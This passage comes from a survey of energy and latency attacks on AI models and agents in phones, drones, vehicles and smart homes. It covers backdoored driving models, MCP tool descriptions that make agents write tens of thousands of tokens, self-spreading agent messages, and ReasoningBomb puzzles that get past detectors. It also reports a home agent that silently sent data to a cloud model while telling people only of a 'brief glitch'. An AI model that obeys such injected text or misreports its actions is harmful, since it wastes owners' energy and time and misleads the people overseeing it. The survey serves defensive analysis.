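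In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a faint reflection as the trigger. They blended images of objects such as bicycles and buses into 10% of the training pictures from a driving dataset. They added irrelevant text, either a story or a false notice about a software update, to the start of the correct answers for those pictures. They trained two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the altered data.

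The trigger often failed to produce the long opening. Depending on the reflected object and the added text, it worked in 0% to 46% of cases on the smaller model and 13% to 43% on the larger one. With bicycle and car reflections, the larger model's rate was below 3% when 5% of the training pictures were poisoned, and between 61% and 71% when 20% were. These last figures need some caution, because the paper lists identical results for both kinds of opening at every poisoning rate except 10%.

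With one reflection, the larger model's average answer grew by about 30%, from 176.7 words to 228.8. The trigger worked in only 28% of those cases, so if the other answers kept their usual length, each successful trigger added about 186 words, roughly doubling the answer.

Liu and colleagues counted words on A100 servers and did not measure response time. At 10 tokens per second, 186 words would take about 25 seconds, but an ordinary 177-word answer would take almost as long. As with the robot signs, a vehicle that had to wait for such an answer before braking would be unsafe even without an attacker. The reflections were also added digitally, so it is unclear whether a real reflection on a windscreen would set off the trigger. If it did, the delay could occur by chance with no attacker nearby.

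### Will the same inputs slow a phone or robot?

An attack should add about the same number of tokens on a phone as on a server if both run the same model with the same settings. The delay will be longer on the phone because each token takes longer to generate. The patches on Qwen3-VL-8B added 535 tokens to the average reply. Generating them would take about 53 seconds at 10 tokens per second, and a phone would probably run a model of that size more slowly.

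Many edge devices can't run the same model, however. Compressed to four bits per weight, Gemma3-27B still needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory for its weights, which is more than most phones have available. Developers therefore choose smaller models and usually compress them. Compression slightly changes the weights, which could make a picture that an attacker tuned to the original model less effective. *ChronoPatch* ran its open models on workstation-class GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory, so its timings don't show how a compressed model on a phone would respond.

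Its tests on four sizes of Qwen3-VL suggest that small models may be easier to attack with pictures:

| Parameters | Increase in reply length | Average attempts to reach the output limit | Success within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.8 times | 312 | 92% |
| 4 billion | 2.7 times | 461 | 82% |
| 8 billion | 2.3 times | 794 | 69% |
| 32 billion | 2.1 times | 1,093 | 36% |

Length may increase more for small models partly because their ordinary replies are shorter, which leaves more room below the same limit. That would not fully explain why the attacker needs so many fewer attempts.

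Signs may affect models differently than patches do. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks* suggests that models with limited reasoning ability may ignore the added text or stop sooner. The patterns for signs and patches could both hold, because a patch disrupts the model's ability to stop, while a sign depends on the model understanding a problem and trying to solve it.

The output limit matters more than either effect. A driving assistant that only needs one-sentence replies could have a limit of 40 tokens. If it took 2 seconds to process the prompt and then generated 10 tokens per second, its slowest reply would take 6 seconds, compared with 73 seconds for the 714-token reply.

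Such a limit can leave the robot without a decision. In the 714-token example, the action appeared only at the end of the reply, so a 40-token limit would have cut it off. If the action came before the explanation, only the explanation would be lost. The limit also applies to each reply separately, and an agent may call its model many times for a single task. With a limit of 500 tokens per reply, ten calls can still produce 5,000 tokens.

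## Tool calls and repeated steps in agents

The energy and time an agent needs for a task are the totals across its steps, so an attacker can increase them by adding steps or by making each step use more energy or take longer.

### Why doubling the steps can more than double the work

At each step, the model reads the owner's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the history of earlier steps. It then writes some text, which may include a tool call. The agent's software runs any tool the model calls and adds the text and the tool's output to the history, so the model has more to read at the next step.

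Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens, the model writes *w* tokens per step, and each tool reply has *r* tokens. Over *n* steps, the model reads

$$nP + (w+r)\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens and writes *nw*. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The table shows an example with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 100 written tokens per step and tool replies of 400 tokens, on a phone that reads 200 tokens per second and writes 10.

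| | 10 steps | 20 steps | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Tokens read, without a cache | 32,500 | 115,000 | 3.5 |
| Tokens read, with a cache | 4,600 | 8,600 | 1.9 |
| Time, without a cache | 263 s | 775 s | 3.0 |
| Time, with a cache | 123 s | 243 s | 2.0 |

A cache stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already read, so each step processes only new text. This removes most of the extra growth. Gu and colleagues note that each new token still takes more work as the history gets longer, roughly in proportion to the history's length, and that most of this work is often moving the stored results through memory. The cache also takes up memory, and if a phone runs short and discards it, the next step has to read the whole history again.

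*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests three attacks that raise different parts of this sum. One encourages the agent to keep complete records by adding messages to its later requests, which makes the history grow faster. Another inserts between 64 and 512 kibibytes of repetitive text into a tool's reply, at most once per task. The third replaces tool replies with false timeout errors that include an instruction to retry. Each error message is only 256 bytes, but every retry requires another run of the model.

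The smallest of the inserted texts has roughly 16,000 tokens, at about four characters per token, and the phone in the example would need about 80 seconds to read it. If the text arrived after the second of ten steps and the phone had no cache, the phone would have to read it in each of the remaining eight steps, which would take almost 11 minutes in total.

### What a local agent costs without an attacker

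Agents can also use a lot of energy on ordinary tasks. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip, using agents that searched the web to answer factual questions or fixed reported bugs in real software. The agents ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters and two models with 30 billion each, one for questions and one for coding. Even compressed to four bits per weight, the larger models need at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

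| Task | Model size | Tasks solved | Average time | Energy per failed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions (SimpleQA) | 1.7 billion | 73% | 20 s | 0.04 Wh |
| Simple questions (SimpleQA) | 30 billion | 86% | 36 s | 0.28 Wh |
| Questions needing several sources (FRAMES) | 1.7 billion | 21% | 37 s | 0.10 Wh |
| Questions needing several sources (FRAMES) | 30 billion | 62% | 61 s | 0.35 Wh |
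| Bug fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) | 30 billion | 19% | 494 s | 3.0 Wh |

In one coding task that lasted about ten minutes, the agent called its model more than 30 times. The GPU's power repeatedly rose above 40 watts, and its temperature stayed above 90 °C for long periods. Power peaked while the model processed its input. Generating output drew less power but took longer.

A failed coding task would use about 3% of a 100 watt-hour laptop battery, which Pham and colleagues calculated from the chip's power readings rather than by running down a battery. Failed tasks used about twice as much energy as successful ones, almost entirely because they took twice as long, averaging 544 seconds compared with 275. Both drew about 20 watts. Since most attempts failed, about 90% of the energy for coding went into tasks the agent never solved.

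### Stopping runs that look likely to fail

AgentStop is designed to detect such failures early. It measures the ten lowest token probabilities in each step, which suggest where the model was uncertain, along with the step's length and how much it repeats the previous step. A small classifier, trained on earlier successes and failures, then determines whether the agent should continue. The classifier runs once, after a step chosen in advance, and uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours.

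For the larger models, the classifier's AUC in the early steps was between 0.6 and 0.7, meaning that it rated a successful run above a failed one 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even such a weak predictor can save energy if it stops only the least promising runs. On the FRAMES questions, stopping after the fifth step reduced wasted energy from 89.5 to 69.8 watt-hours (22%) and lost 1.6% of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved. Telling the agent to be concise saved 17.5% and lost 3.3%.

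The energy savings reported for AgentStop were calculated from logs of completed runs, without stopping any agent early. For coding, it would have saved 18% to 19% of the wasted energy, and Brave's *AgentStop* announcement gives the loss of solved tasks as about 3%. Across the harder question-answering and coding tests, Pham and colleagues summarise the result as a 15% to 20% cut in wasted energy with less than a 5% loss of utility.

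The method may be less useful on phones, which usually run small models. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the classifier did no better than guessing. A classifier trained on one model also failed to work on the other.

Pham and colleagues did not test AgentStop against an attacker, but it would probably miss many deliberate attacks because it only predicts whether a run will fail. If an attack wastes energy but still lets the agent finish its task, even a perfect predictor of success would let the run continue.

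An attacker could also influence the signals AgentStop uses. If a tool's output includes an instruction to write out a predictable list, the model assigns nearly all the probability to each token it writes, so its confidence appears high. The length and repetition of the steps might still reveal the attack, but an attacker who knew when the classifier runs could start the attack afterwards. Confusing text could instead lower the model's confidence and make AgentStop end tasks that would have succeeded.

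### Tools that ask for more and more calls

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server describes each tool in text and returns its results. The model relies on this text to decide how to use the tool. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls such a server and changes only the wording.

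The altered text presents the tool as a procedure with several stages and instructs the agent to write something long at each one. The server returns the correct result only at the last stage. Because the tool keeps its name and still works, the owner may notice only the delay. An automated search found effective wording by making small edits and keeping those that lengthened the output while the agent still solved its task.

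The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and test set. A task counts in the last column only if the agent both solved it and wrote the long output.

| Model and test set | Tokens written, ordinary | Tokens written, attacked | Factor | Solved, ordinary | Solved with long output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% |
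| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |

Most of the twelve averages exceeded 60,000 tokens. The model that wrote the fewest tokens under attack had the largest factor, 658, because its ordinary answers were the shortest.

Limiting the length of each reply did not prevent this, because the model could write up to 16,384 tokens per reply and a budget of six tool calls allowed almost 100,000 in total. Asking the model to check its own behaviour and having other models judge the whole run each caught at most 3% of the attacks, probably because the long text looked like a required part of using the tool.

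Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560 under attack. They ran a simulated agent loop on a server with eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, which handled 25 queries at once. With Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, energy use rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. These totals appear to cover all 261 queries, which would mean about 12 watt-hours per query under attack.

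The token counts allow a rough estimate of battery use on a phone, although the server's energy figures don't apply there. In the earlier iPhone benchmark, about 16,000 tokens used 5% of the charge, so a single request that took 60,000 tokens could use almost a fifth. Pham and colleagues cite a measurement in which a somewhat larger model on an older iPhone used about 0.1% of the battery per 100 tokens. At that rate, the same request would use more than half the charge.

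Both estimates assume that a phone-sized model would follow the tool's instructions for that long and that the agent's settings would allow it. Pham and colleagues limited their question-answering agent to ten steps of 512 tokens, plus one more for a final answer, so it could write at most 5,632 tokens, about nine times its usual 600 on FRAMES. Other agents may have no such limits. Luo, Dai and colleagues argue in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* that a lack of comprehensive control over resources leaves agents open to resource exhaustion.

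### Messages that keep several agents busy

Agents that exchange messages can also create work for each other. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a user drew two live agents into a conversation that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A user stepped in every few messages and made them write more, so the agents did not keep the conversation going by themselves.

That is about as many tokens as one attacked query in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but spread over nine days. At the iPhone benchmark's rate, these tokens would use roughly 2% of a phone's charge per day. The same agents also readily started background programs with no condition for stopping. On a battery-powered device, a program that keeps waking the processor could drain the battery more than the conversation does.

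*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a message that each agent keeps repeating and passes on to every agent it can reach. An agent counts as blocked once it gives only this response. In groups of ten agents, the attack blocked 30% to 92%, depending on the model and the software that connected them. A plainer instruction to repeat an action and pass it on blocked 31% to 64%. In a separate test with six agents talking freely, *CORBA* blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

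A blocked agent is useless to its owner, but it doesn't necessarily use much energy. If it only repeats a short message, it may do less computation per turn than an agent doing real work, though battery drain also depends on how many turns it takes.

*Mobius Injection* is a message that also circulates without a stopping condition, but it is meant to become more complex with each agent that processes it. If the message started with 500 tokens and gained 500 at every hop, the agents would read a total of 27,500 tokens over ten hops and 105,000 over twenty. This total grows in the same way as the number of tokens a single agent processes when it rereads its history at every step without a cache.

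When all the agents run on one server, the extra work adds to a single bill, and the operator can see the total and stop it. If each agent ran on its own battery, the damage would depend on how the messages were distributed. For example, if nine delivery robots communicate only through a tenth, and each sends it one message per round and gets a reply, the tenth runs its model nine times as often as any other. Its battery is likely to run out first, which ends the loop but also leaves the other nine unable to coordinate. In the *CORBA* experiments, the attack also spread fastest in this star-shaped arrangement, reaching its peak in about four turns.

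Separate batteries would also make the attack harder to notice, because each owner would see only one device's share of the traffic. A robot that normally slept between deliveries would lose the most battery life, since every message would wake it.

### Has anyone measured these attacks on a battery-powered device?

Nobody appears to have measured how much energy these attacks use on a battery-powered device. The energy figures in *Beyond Max Tokens* come from a server. *CORBA* counts blocked agents, most of which used commercial models over the internet, and *Agents of Chaos* counts tokens. *Mobius Injection* seems to have no published measurement of battery drain. Pham and colleagues measured energy on a battery-powered laptop, but with no attacker involved.

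The missing experiment looks feasible because the AgentStop code is public, records power on Apple computers and Nvidia's Jetson boards, and already runs an agent that uses tools. A researcher could connect that agent to an altered tool server and compare its energy use per task with and without the attack.

### Phone agents and the age of the screen

Some phone agents operate apps by taking a screenshot, asking a model what to do, and then tapping or typing. By the time they act, the screenshot is several seconds old. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay at 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for six Android agents. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) found a similar delay on a desktop system, with a mean of 6.51 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds over ten tasks.

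Xu's agent used a cloud model, as Android agents commonly do, so the gap can include network time. Neither range therefore measures how fast a phone can run a model.

A phone agent's deadline is mostly soft, because a late tap still works if the screen hasn't changed. The risk grows gradually with the delay. Suppose something changes the screen at random, on average once a minute, such as an incoming call or a page that reloads. The chance that it has changed after *t* seconds is

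$$1 - e^{-t/60}$$

This chance is about 7% after 4.18 seconds and 23% after 15.43 seconds. If an attack doubled the longer gap, it would rise to 40%. The risk grows gradually, and the result never suddenly becomes worthless, but some screens impose a firm deadline. If a login code expires after 30 seconds, an agent that needs 15 seconds can use it, but one that needs 31 cannot.

Delays in an agent with a local model could easily exceed the gaps Xu measured. At 10 tokens per second, an attack that added 200 tokens of reasoning would delay the tap by 20 seconds. A smaller attack would be hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness, because those gaps varied by a factor of four without any slowdown attack. A five-second delay on the fastest task would be well within the normal range.

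The delay can also increase energy use. If the screen has changed and the tap does nothing, the agent has to take a new screenshot and run its model again on a longer history.

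## Which deployments are most exposed

Twenty extra seconds of computation may cost a phone's owner some patience, but could cost a drone's owner the drone. The four premises in the introduction help explain such differences once they become questions about a particular device. A fifth question concerns recovery:

1. Who can place input before the model, or alter the model itself?
2. How much headroom does the work have, meaning the distance between its ordinary amount and the most that the configuration allows?
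3. How little energy or time does the device have to spare?
4. Which limit or fallback takes effect before the battery is empty or the deadline has passed?
5. How soon can a person recharge or restart the device?

Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether a slower model makes the system fail, and questions 2 to 4 cover most of them. The other two, a growing backlog and shared hardware, matter mainly for cameras and cloud services. None of the six concerns access to the device or its recovery.

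| Setting | Likely delivery channel | What fails first | Likely consequence | Recharge or restart | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and laptop assistants | Email, web page or tool reply | The owner's patience, then the battery | Slow or missing answer | Within hours, by the owner | Extra output measured on servers; battery drain under attack inferred |
| Always-on sensors and wearables | Repeated sounds or movements, or an altered model | Battery | Device off until someone recharges it | Minutes for glasses, possibly months for a remote sensor | Mostly inferred; some energy figures simulated |
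| Drones and mobile robots | Sign, projected pattern or radio message | Time to react | Collision or unwanted stop | Often needs someone on site | Slowdown measured on edge computers and servers; crashes inferred |
| Vehicles | Projected pattern or message from another vehicle | Time to brake | Late braking or unwanted stop | Depends on whether a driver is present | Delay measured on edge computers and a closed testbed; collisions simulated |
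| Mains-powered home hubs and cameras | Sensor data, message or add-on software | Processing capacity | Backlog, skipped frames or slow commands | Within minutes if someone is home | Detector slowdown measured on edge computers; effect on a home inferred |
| Devices that share a cloud model | Other customers' requests | Server capacity | Long waits for everyone | Only the operator can add capacity | Processing times measured; waiting times simulated |

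No setting in the table combines easy access, a small margin and strong evidence of harm. A laptop agent without limits on steps or tokens is probably the easiest to attack, because it reads text from strangers. A fast drone that steers by camera is probably the least able to tolerate a delay, but the attacker has to reach its sensors or its messages.

### Phones and laptops

Android apps can use Gemini Nano, a language model that runs in a system service. Google's *Gemini Nano* lists custom text generation and agents among the model's uses. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, the model runs entirely on the device, and the system limits how apps can use it. An app that makes too many requests in a short period receives a "busy" error, and one that exceeds a longer quota, such as a daily one, receives an error about its battery use. The system also refuses requests from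 any app that is not in the foreground.

A malicious email therefore can't keep Gemini Nano running overnight on an idle phone. But an attacker could use a few crafted documents to exhaust a mail app's quota. This wouldn't drain the battery, but the owner would lose the app's summaries until the quota resets.

Apple's on-device model has a tighter limit on each task, with a context window of 4,096 tokens per session, according to Apple's technical note *TN3193* (last updated in March 2026). Instructions, questions, tool descriptions, tool results and answers all share this space, so a web page that fills 3,000 tokens leaves fewer than 1,100 for the answer. When the window is full, the app gets an error and the session can't continue.

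At the rates in the iPhone benchmark, an answer that took up all 4,096 tokens would use only about 1% of the battery and take between 100 seconds and three minutes to generate. These figures are rough because the benchmark used a different model. The owner would notice the delay long before the battery ran down.

The limit applies to each session, however, and an app can start another one. Apple suggests doing this after an overflow and carrying over a summary or selected parts of the old session. An agent that did so automatically could write 41,000 tokens in ten sessions, which would use about 12% of the charge at the same rate. The summary might also include a malicious instruction from the old session.

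Apps in the background face stricter limits. In the developer thread *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework*, an Apple engineer says rate limiting applies when the device is on battery and the app is in the background. *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* (Ravi, 2026), a developer's summary of answers from Apple's labs, reports that foreground apps on a Mac have no rate limit. A laptop owner can also install an agent that uses an open model and bypasses these services, leaving only the limits its developer chose. In the *AgentStop* measurements, a single failed coding task used about 3% of a laptop battery without any attacker.

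An attacker could also slow a phone's model by changing the code around it. Huang and colleagues describe a method that adds malicious code to the steps that resize and rotate images before inference. This affected inference latency in real Android apps without changing the model, but the attacker had to repackage the app and get someone to install it. Huang's team calls energy-latency attacks on phones "largely underexplored".

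### Doorbells, sensors and glasses

Many always-on devices run networks far smaller than a language model. Texas Instruments' *How edge AI-accelerated Arm® Cortex®-M0+ MCUs bring more brain power to electronics* (2026) describes small, low-power chips called microcontrollers that recognise spoken keywords or gestures in smart rings and watches. One keyword network runs more than 90 times faster on a microcontroller with a neural processing unit (NPU) than on a standard one.

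If a keyword-spotting network runs the same layers for every sound, and the chip doesn't skip zeros, an attacker can do little to make one inference take longer. The hardware that the network wakes may be a better target. A false keyword might wake a larger processor or a radio, and a loudspeaker could repeat the keyword all day. The energy used by each false wake-up would then matter much more than the energy used to recognise the keyword.

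Battery-powered doorbells show how much the number of events can matter. Google's *Troubleshoot low battery issues for Nest cameras and doorbells* gives these typical figures for the battery version of the Nest Doorbell:

| Recorded events per day | Battery life |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | About 6 months |
| 13–16 | About 2.5 months |
| 25–30 | About 1 month |

Someone who caused 25 extra events a day at a quiet house could therefore cut the doorbell's battery life to about a sixth. The figures cover video recording and everything else the doorbell does during an event, so they don't show how much of the energy its AI uses. An owner can respond by changing the settings. For the related Nest Cam, Google's *Get the Most from your Nest Cam Battery Life* recommends lowering video quality, using an automatic battery saver or switching off motion detection, although the last defeats part of the camera's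 purpose.

Smart glasses have much less charge to spare, but their wearer is present and can deal with the problem. Meta's *Battery life on AI glasses* lists a battery life of up to eight hours of moderate use for the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses and up to four for the first. In a "live AI" session, the wearer can keep asking questions without repeating the wake phrase. Pausing the session turns off the camera and microphone, according to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*.

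If a malicious sign doubled the glasses' power draw for 20 minutes, the wearer would lose an extra 20 minutes of normal use. Meta (2025) reports that 20 minutes of charging restores up to half the battery, so a short charging break would more than make up for the loss. An attack that drained a smaller share of the charge from a sensor on a remote bridge could do more harm if nobody planned to visit the sensor before the next summer.

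### Drones and vehicles

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has a collision-prevention feature that relies on distance readings. According to PX4's *Collision Prevention*, if the autopilot receives no readings for more than half a second, it sets the horizontal speed command to zero. After five seconds without data, it switches to a mode that holds the drone in place. To fly on, the pilot has to turn the feature off or choose a different flight mode.

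A drone moving at 8 metres per second travels 4 metres if it waits half a second before braking. A fallback that triggers only when data stops arriving also won't activate if a slow vision model still sends a distance reading every 50 milliseconds, even if each reading describes the scene 600 milliseconds earlier.

On many drones, a separate onboard computer runs the vision and planning models and sends commands to the PX4 autopilot. *[Release] AI Flight Integrity Observer* announces an open-source monitoring tool that checks whether those commands are still fresh and consistent when that computer is under heavy load. The announcement warns that, over a poor radio link, commands can become old or irregular while remaining valid in form. The tool only observes, so the drone still needs something else to make it stop.

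Drones can also allow for delay. The PX4 autopilot has a setting for the expected delay in sensor readings and in the drone's response, which the documentation describes as a conservative estimate to tune for each vehicle. If the operator bases it on ordinary flights, an attack can cause a delay longer than the setting. A larger value would allow for more delay, but the drone would presumably have to fly slower or brake earlier.

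Extra energy use is rarely a road vehicle's main weakness. An extra 100 watts for an hour uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, about 0.2% of a 60 kilowatt-hour car battery. The vehicle has much less time to spare, and more than one part of its software can cause delays. Gu and colleagues point out that a vehicle that plans with a vision-language model could face delays in its detector, tracker, laser scanner, shared data and planner at once. They found no test of a defence across all of these.

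SlowTrack caused crashes in simulation and CP-FREEZER caused delays on a closed testbed, which shows that long delays are possible. Neither result measures the crash risk for a production car, which may have a different deadline, different sensors and a fallback that stops it.

### A large slowdown and a small one

A shop has a mains-powered camera that counts visitors for a daily report. It records 5 frames per second and takes 40 milliseconds to process each one, so it spends a fifth of its time processing. An attack that slows processing 13-fold, as Overload did on a Jetson NX, raises the time per frame to 520 milliseconds.

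If the attack lasts an hour, the camera records 18,000 frames but processes only about 6,900. Clearing the backlog takes another two hours because the camera also has to process new frames, so the daily report might be a little late. If the camera draws 6 watts more when processing frames than when idle, the attack uses about 14 extra watt-hours, roughly what a 10-watt bulb uses in an hour and a half.

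A drone might fly between trees at 8 metres per second and detect obstacles from 12 metres away. It needs 8 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The remaining 4 metres give it 500 milliseconds to recognise a tree and start braking. Its software normally takes 400 milliseconds, which leaves 100 milliseconds of slack.

If an attack makes this calculation take just 1.5 times as long, or 600 milliseconds, the drone travels 4.8 metres before it starts to brake, and then hits the tree at about 2.5 metres per second. The attack barely affects the battery. If the motors draw 200 watts and the attack raises the computer's power from 10 watts to 15, a 20-minute flight becomes about 28 seconds shorter.

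The camera's safety depends on its task as well as its power supply. If it also had to report intruders and processed frames in order, by the end of the hour it would be analysing pictures about 37 minutes old. A camera that always skipped to the newest frame would raise the alarm after about half a second of processing, or up to about a second if it first had to finish an older frame.

### What the smart-home study shows

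Home hubs are hard to drain because they run on mains power, but their agents may depend on computers elsewhere. *HearthNet* (2026) coordinates several specialised agents on three classes of local hardware but still uses hosted language models, which its developers plan to replace with local ones. In such a home, an attack that lengthens the model's answers mostly uses the cloud provider's electricity, but the resident waits longer for a light to come on and may pay for the extra tokens.

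Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three arrangements in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*. In the first, a cloud agent makes decisions on a remote server. In the second, agents on local hardware exchange messages within the home. The third is a hybrid that keeps quick actions local and sends heavy model work to the cloud. In the testbed, three agents controlled lights, switches and other devices in daily use. The agents ran on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer.

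The most relevant experiment sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could hold. The agent's software silently switched to a cloud model from Anthropic. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the home's message traffic showed nothing unusual. The researchers discovered the switch by monitoring the network, where requests for the address of Anthropic's server rose from zero to ten.

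This fallback let the agent recover, but it sent data from the home to an outside company without notice. At four characters per token, the same input would be more than six times as long as Apple's context window, so an app without a fallback would have returned an error. The same overload attack can therefore leak private data on one system and cause an outage on another.

It is less clear that the experiment forced an agent to switch from a local model to a cloud one. Zhan and colleagues describe the overloaded model as local, but they list Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model for that phone and state that the agents' model calls went to cloud providers. The agent may instead have switched from one cloud service to another. Under the paper's definitions, the testbed is also closer to the hybrid arrangement than to the purely local one.

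The study found two other ways to interrupt the agents, neither of which made a model work harder:

- The researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, which forced it to reconnect through a USB cable. Its agent was unreachable for 35.7 seconds, of which 33.6 went to restoring the network. Reconnecting to the message system alone took an average of 9 milliseconds in a separate test.
- After a series of forged messages, the main agent stopped trusting the whole message channel and refused genuine commands. A person had to confirm them through a separate chat app.

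A burst of 100 messages didn't slow the message system. The test is too small to rule out flooding, but it suggests that the model or the network connection would cause a long delay before the messages did.

Zhan and colleagues did not report energy use, battery life or model response times. Their study therefore shows that an oversized input can trigger a fallback and that a home agent can lose its connection, but it gives no amplification factor for either. The study also covered only one home network with three agents.

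Outsiders do have ways to reach such agents. Zhan and colleagues cite more than 40,000 exposed installations of OpenClaw, the agent software they used, and 1,184 malicious packages in its library of add-ons. An add-on can feed text to the model or change how often the model runs. But its author may find other attacks, such as stealing passwords, more profitable than slowing the agent down.

### When many devices depend on one server

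When a device relies on a shared cloud model, any other customer of that model may be able to cause delays without access to the device or its surroundings, as in the GateDrain simulations. The device's owner may still have to wait after recharging or restarting it.

Services that run language models are also exposed because they process many requests together and keep a cache for each conversation in memory. Gu and colleagues describe Fill and Squeeze, an attack on this memory and on the software that decides which request runs next. In their tests, attacking these two targets directly had more effect than simply making answers longer. When the memory runs out, the service may repeatedly suspend some requests while others wait behind them.

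When an attack overloads a service that devices rely on, the effect depends on what each device can do by itself. A camera with a small local classifier can still return a less accurate answer immediately. A home agent with no local model can't interpret new requests until the service recovers, although ordinary wall switches still work. The service's operator can add servers or block accounts, often faster than the owner of a stranded drone can respond, but one overloaded service can affect thousands of devices at once.

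### Why not just cover the camera?

An attacker standing next to a device has simpler options than an energy or latency attack. They can tape over a doorbell's camera, jam its Wi-Fi, or possibly stop a small robot by throwing a stone. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists depriving a drone of sensor data and depleting its battery as known attacks, along with malware and altered firmware. In the smart-home study, turning off Wi-Fi was enough to produce a 35-second gap.

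This objection is right for many attackers. Someone who wants a doorbell to stop recording tonight has no reason to study its neural network, and even the crude method of walking past it 25 times a day would take about a month. Projecting a pattern onto a road also seems an unlikely choice for ordinary vandalism, because it takes so much preparation.

The objection also applies to some remote attackers. Zhan and colleagues cite a breach in February 2026 that exposed about 7,000 DJI robot vacuum cleaners to remote control through compromised credentials. An attacker with that much control can switch a machine off. An energy-latency attack makes the most sense for someone who can get content to a model but can't control the device or touch it.

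Attackers can use email, web pages and tool descriptions to reach many devices at once. One malicious page can reach thousands of assistants in different cities, whereas tape must be applied to each camera separately. A tampered model can likewise affect every device that installs it. These channels deserve more attention than printed signs, even though most phone and laptop owners risk little more than a slow answer.

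A nearby attacker might prefer a delay to a blackout if the system handles a blackout safely. Covering or jamming a drone's distance sensors can trigger PX4's half-second fallback, and a blank picture may alert a camera's owner. A stream of valid but old data might trigger neither response. This is a reason to test robots and vehicles against delayed results as well as missing ones, even if few attackers would make the effort.

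## Limits on computation, energy and time

A device's owner can try to detect and refuse malicious inputs, or can limit the computation, energy and time that any input may use. Detection requires distinguishing malicious inputs from legitimate requests that are hard to answer. A limit avoids this problem because it applies to every input, but it also cuts off some legitimate work.

### What detectors miss

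Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at great length. During training, they predicted the length of the target model's reply from its internal values, which took about 0.2 milliseconds. Generating the full reply to a strong puzzle could take more than three minutes, so waiting for it would have slowed training as the puzzles improved. The training also kept the puzzles close to ordinary language.

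They then tried to detect the attack on the model Qwen3-32B. A prompt detector combined a filter for improbable text with GPT-4o, which assessed whether the prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. An output detector gave GPT-4o the first 2,000 tokens of the reply.

| Input | Average output, tokens | Flagged from prompt | Flagged from output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
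| Simple factual questions | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio (gibberish prompts) | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS (very long prompts) | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Decoy problems in retrieved text | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| *ReasoningBomb* | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

*ReasoningBomb* evaded the prompt detector 99.8% of the time, the output detector 98.7% of the time, and both together 98.4% of the time. Used together, the detectors flagged its puzzles only slightly more often than real competition problems.

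This result doesn't show that every detector would fail, because the experiment covered only one text filter and one judge model. Together they caught two older attacks every time, but neither measured time, energy or the length of the reply. The judge read only the first 2,000 tokens, since waiting for the whole reply would have used the time and energy it was meant to save. The average attack produced a reply almost ten times that long. A program that counts tokens would easily notice this, but it couldn't tell the attack from a difficult mathematics problem. Its only useful response would be to stop long replies in general, so it would work as a length limit rather than as a detector.

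Gu and colleagues point out that a limit has no bypass rate for the quantity it bounds, because it doesn't classify inputs. It therefore also restricts legitimate inputs that exceed it. The operator's choice of limit determines how many legitimate inputs are affected, whereas a detector's error rate can worsen as attackers improve.

A limit reduces the damage without removing it. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that processes requests one at a time, with 10% of them malicious, and varied the maximum length of a reply:

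| Limit per reply | Computing time taken by the attack | Fall in legitimate requests processed |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| About 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| About 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| About 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

These shares imply that a malicious request took about 3.4 times as long as an ordinary one under the lowest limit and about 16 times as long under the highest. The simulation used eight data-centre chips and only ten attack prompts, so the exact figures won't carry over to a home hub. But the hub would have the same kind of queue if one model served the whole household.

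### From requests for brevity to hard limits

Developers can shorten a model's output in several ways. The table lists them as Gu and colleagues rank them, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Control | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | Concise CoT asks the model to reason briefly | Nothing; the model may ignore it |
| Training for shorter output | CoT-Valve adjusts the model's weights | Shorter output on the tasks tested, with no maximum |
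| Statistical stopping rule | Conformal Thinking stops when more reasoning seems unlikely to help | A statistical guarantee that depends on stated assumptions |
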